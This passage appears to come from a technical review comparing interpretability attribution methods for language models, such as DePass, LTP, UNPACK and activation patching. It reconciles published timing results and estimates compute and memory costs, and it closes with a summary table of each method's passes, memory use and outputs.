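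The layer 0 component may still have a causal role. Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP was the only MLP GPT-2 small needed for the name task. Such a component can be essential to the model without helping it choose between the names.

A researcher can look for this problem by running the attribution on a control prompt and comparing the scores, but the check is imperfect. On the control prompts, components of the known circuit appeared among the traced sources only about 15 percentage points less often in layers 7 and 8, while components outside the circuit appeared up to 19 points less often in some layers. The check also requires a suitable control, which Chen and colleagues could not find for a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a year with a later one.

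### Why one pass can take as long as a thousand

Published timings for DePass appear to conflict. Hong and colleagues scored every neuron in one middle layer and found it much faster than ablation, but Jantsch and colleagues found it about as slow as activation patching.

Hong and colleagues' times, in seconds, were as follows. The last column divides the ablation time by the number of neurons.

| Model | Layers | Neurons scored | Ablation | DePass | Ablation time per neuron |
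|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 11,008 | 321.04 | 7.22 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 8,192 | 234.77 | 2.91 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 8,192 | 134.76 | 2.23 | 0.016 |

DePass was between 44 and 81 times faster than ablation. But ablating one neuron took as long in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the 7-billion one, and about a millisecond per layer in all three models. Hong and colleagues therefore probably ablated neurons one at a time on short prompts, so the GPU spent most of its time on fixed overheads. Batching the ablations would have been much faster.

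DePass avoids most of this overhead by sending thousands of parts through a layer together, but it still has to do the arithmetic for each one. Each part goes through the value and output matrices of attention, and the MLP compares it with every neuron's key and gives it a share of every neuron's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, this uses about 138 million of the 218 million weights in a layer, assuming one key per neuron as in the published equations, so each part takes about 63% as much arithmetic as an ordinary forward pass.

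Splitting a 1,000-token prompt into individual tokens with DePass takes about as much arithmetic as 630 ordinary passes, compared with 1,000 passes for removing each token in turn. Skipping the empty parts can roughly halve the work for DePass, and reusing the results for positions before the missing token can do the same for removal. DePass is "single pass" because it goes through the layers once, but the work in each layer grows with the number of parts.

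That matches Jantsch and colleagues' times for SQuAD, also in seconds:

| Model | Activation patching | DePass | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,371 | 5,452 | 129 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7,229 | 6,987 | 142 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7,337 | 4,905 | 119 |
| Mistral-7B | 9,604 | 10,809 | 171 |

The paper does not specify what was scored or how many prompts these times cover, but it was probably tokens that were scored. On Llama-3.1-8B, patching took three times as long as LTP on Known 1000 and 42 times as long on SQuAD. A forward and a backward pass together take as long as two or three forward passes, so if patching ran one forward pass per token, the prompts would be six to nine tokens long on Known 1000 and about 80 to 125 on SQuAD. Those lengths are plausible for these datasets. Scoring thousands of neurons would have produced a far larger gap.

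The two sets of timings are therefore compatible. DePass is fast for scoring many neurons on a short prompt, especially compared with unbatched ablation, but it has little or no speed advantage over removal when scoring the tokens of a long prompt.

DePass needs a new split for every layer, so scoring the neurons in all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B at 7.22 seconds per layer would take about four minutes per prompt. Unbatched ablation would take almost three hours.

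Memory is a tighter limit. An ordinary hidden state for 1,000 tokens in a model of width 4,096, stored as 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, takes 8.2 megabytes. Splitting it 1,000 ways requires a thousand times as much:

1,000 positions · 1,000 parts · 4,096 numbers · 2 bytes = 8.2 GB

DePass only has to store the split state for one layer at a time, but it also needs working space for that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, computing the shares for all 14,336 neurons of one MLP together would take another 28.7 GB. The model's weights take 16 GB, so the whole calculation would not fit on the 40 GB GPUs that Jantsch and colleagues used. At 10,000 tokens, the split state alone would take 819 GB.

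Scoring neurons takes little memory when the prompt is short. Ten positions with 11,009 parts each take 0.9 GB, which helps explain how DePass could score a whole layer in seconds.

Processing the parts in groups keeps memory within limits but requires more passes. Jantsch and colleagues measured peak memory of 15.6 GB for patching, 17.2 GB for DePass and 17.5 GB for LTP on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B. The model itself takes up most of this memory. Grouping lets the researcher choose how much memory DePass uses, so the similar figures do not mean that it needs little.

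LTP has a different memory problem, because it stores values from every layer for the backward pass. For a 1,000-token prompt, the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B take about 2 GB, which also grows with the square of the prompt length. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that very long prompts and very large models remain demanding.

UNPACK's preparation time grows with the number of heads per layer, the prompt length and the square of the number of layers. By this formula, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads takes about 19 times as long to prepare as GPT-2 small, not counting the effect of its wider vectors. Processing one source layer at a time keeps memory use proportional to the number of layers.

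The table summarises what each method costs and returns. Except for MAttr, the passes are for one prompt.

| Method | Passes | Main memory use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePass | One forward, then one decomposed forward per group of parts | Current state multiplied by the parts in a group | A vector for each part, which can be scored against any output token; one starting layer per run |
| Input×gradient | One forward, one backward | Activations from every layer | Scores for all components and one output |
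| Integrated gradients | One forward and one backward per step, usually 20 to 300 steps | Activations for one step at a time | Scores that sum to the change from the baseline |
| AttnLRP, LTP | One forward, one backward | Activations and attention weights from every layer | Scores for all components and one output |
| Attribution patching, RelP | Two forward, one backward | Activations from both prompts | Estimated patching effects for all components |
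| UNPACK | One forward, then a backward trace | Component outputs and interaction scores | Token scores, interaction strengths and paths |
| Ablation, activation patching | One forward per component, plus reference runs | Little more than an ordinary run | The exact effect of each replacement on any output |
| MAttr | One forward and one backward per training step; 5,000 steps per task in the extended benchmark | Activations and the learned scores | One ranking per task |
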